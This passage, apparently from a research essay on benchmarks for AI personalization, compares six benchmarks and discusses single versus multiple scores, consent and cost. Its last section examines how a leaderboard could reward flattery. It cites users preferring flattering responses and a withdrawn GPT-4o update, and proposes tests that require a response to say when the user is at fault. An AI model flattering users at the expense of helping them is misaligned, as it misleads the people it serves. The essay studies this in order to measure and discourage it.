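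Results also depend on who takes part. According to Hong and colleagues' judge, personalized responses suited users who often gave feedback but not those who rarely or never did, who made up 66% of the sample. A study of paid volunteers who enjoy rating things could therefore find a benefit that most customers wouldn't notice.

### How existing benchmarks compare

The table sets six existing tests against the requirements, as their designers published them.

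| Requirement | Pref-LaMP | LaMP-QA | PersonalLLM | P-ContextBench | UXBench Pro | PRISM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the user | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Independent scoring | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Generic baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swap control | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Noise ceiling | No | No | Not needed | Not needed | No | Partly |
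| Separate scores | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Later requests, new users | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| About 200 users | No | Likely | Simulated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts live choices | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Renewal | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

PRISM-X's strength is that real users judged the responses, but that also means nobody can score a new policy without bringing people back. Any laboratory can run P-ContextBench, and Brown and colleagues' pipeline can generate new questions, but the answer key doesn't come from real people.

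UXBench Pro comes closest to combining the two, since it takes its requests from real users and tests its judge against recorded choices. However, the judge is built on Hunyuan-3, one of the seven assistants it grades. UXBench Pro reports a correlation of 0.86 between the judge's ranking and how often conversations resolved the user's problem, but a simulated user decided whether the problem was resolved. The correlation therefore shows that two automatic evaluators agree, but not that the judge predicts live behaviour.

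### One score or several

Many researchers would object to putting G at the top of a leaderboard. They would find a suite of narrow tests more useful, because a developer can see what went wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between questions about science and questions about art and sports, which an overall score would hide. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes two ways of building an AI agent that had similar success rates on single requests, but one was 4.2 times slower on follow-up requests. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, though they accept that a combined measure can help when no single measure is adequate.

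There is some justification for using a single number. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites evidence that benchmark results often have a low-dimensional structure, meaning that a few underlying qualities account for much of the difference between models. Sometimes the structure is nearly one-dimensional, so models good at one thing tend to be good at others. The paper looks for conditions under which different measures can yield a consistent overall ranking. One condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it.

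That is doubtful for personalization, though it may hold for general ability. On LUNAR, models that personalized more tended to get lower privacy grades, so any average depends on how much weight the designers give to privacy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also notes that overall rankings become less stable as a suite adds tasks and measures.

The narrow tests are better for diagnosis, and the case for them is stronger here than for MMLU or GSM8K. But researchers who compare methods still need to agree on a main result, or each paper will report the measure that favors its own method. Reporting G first, without averaging it with anything else, is a reasonable compromise because a policy then can't make up for a poor privacy score by personalizing more.

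### Consent and cost

Brown and colleagues built their benchmark from invented people because real messages and calendars are hard to collect or share ethically. Cost is the weaker part of the case against using real data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour for a roughly half-hour task and collected about 1,000 judgments. At the same rate, eight hours from each of 280 people would cost about $31,000, before fees and engineering. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains language models.

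Consent is harder. PRISM shows that researchers can release conversations with participants' consent, but a history detailed enough to personalize from may identify someone even without a name, and nobody can recall a public file when a participant changes their mind. Removing identifying details also removes some of what a policy would use. In UXBench Pro, for example, a language model rewrote every request, and the profile reduces each user to seven broad categories.

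The secure server in the design avoids publishing the data, but companies would have to let their models run on it, or participants would have to agree to their data going to each company. Outsiders also couldn't check the answer key for mistakes, as they did with MMLU. A public practice set with invented users would let teams develop their methods, but everyone would have to trust whoever runs the server for the main results. The objection is therefore stronger against a benchmark that anyone can download, like GSM8K, than against a shared benchmark in general.

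### Whether a leaderboard would reward flattery

If users decide what counts as a good response, developers may learn to please users without helping them. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more flattering responses, and users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. A public ranking would add to the pressure on developers to please users.

Criteria written before the user sees any answer offer some protection against flattery. Someone deciding whether to leave a job might want the financial risks, the effect on their pension and a blunt opinion, so a response would get no credit for praising their courage. The annual live test lacks this protection because people choose between finished conversations. Asking them again a week later, when they have had time to act on the advice, might help, but they could still prefer an assistant because it agreed with them.

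The separate scores should therefore include a test like the one in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, where the user is plainly at fault and the response has to say so. The organizers could refuse to rank any policy that fails it. They would have to choose the pass mark, and some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a policy that encourages a user who asked for encouragement is doing what the user wants. It should lose marks only if its response also includes something false or hides a problem the user needs to know about.
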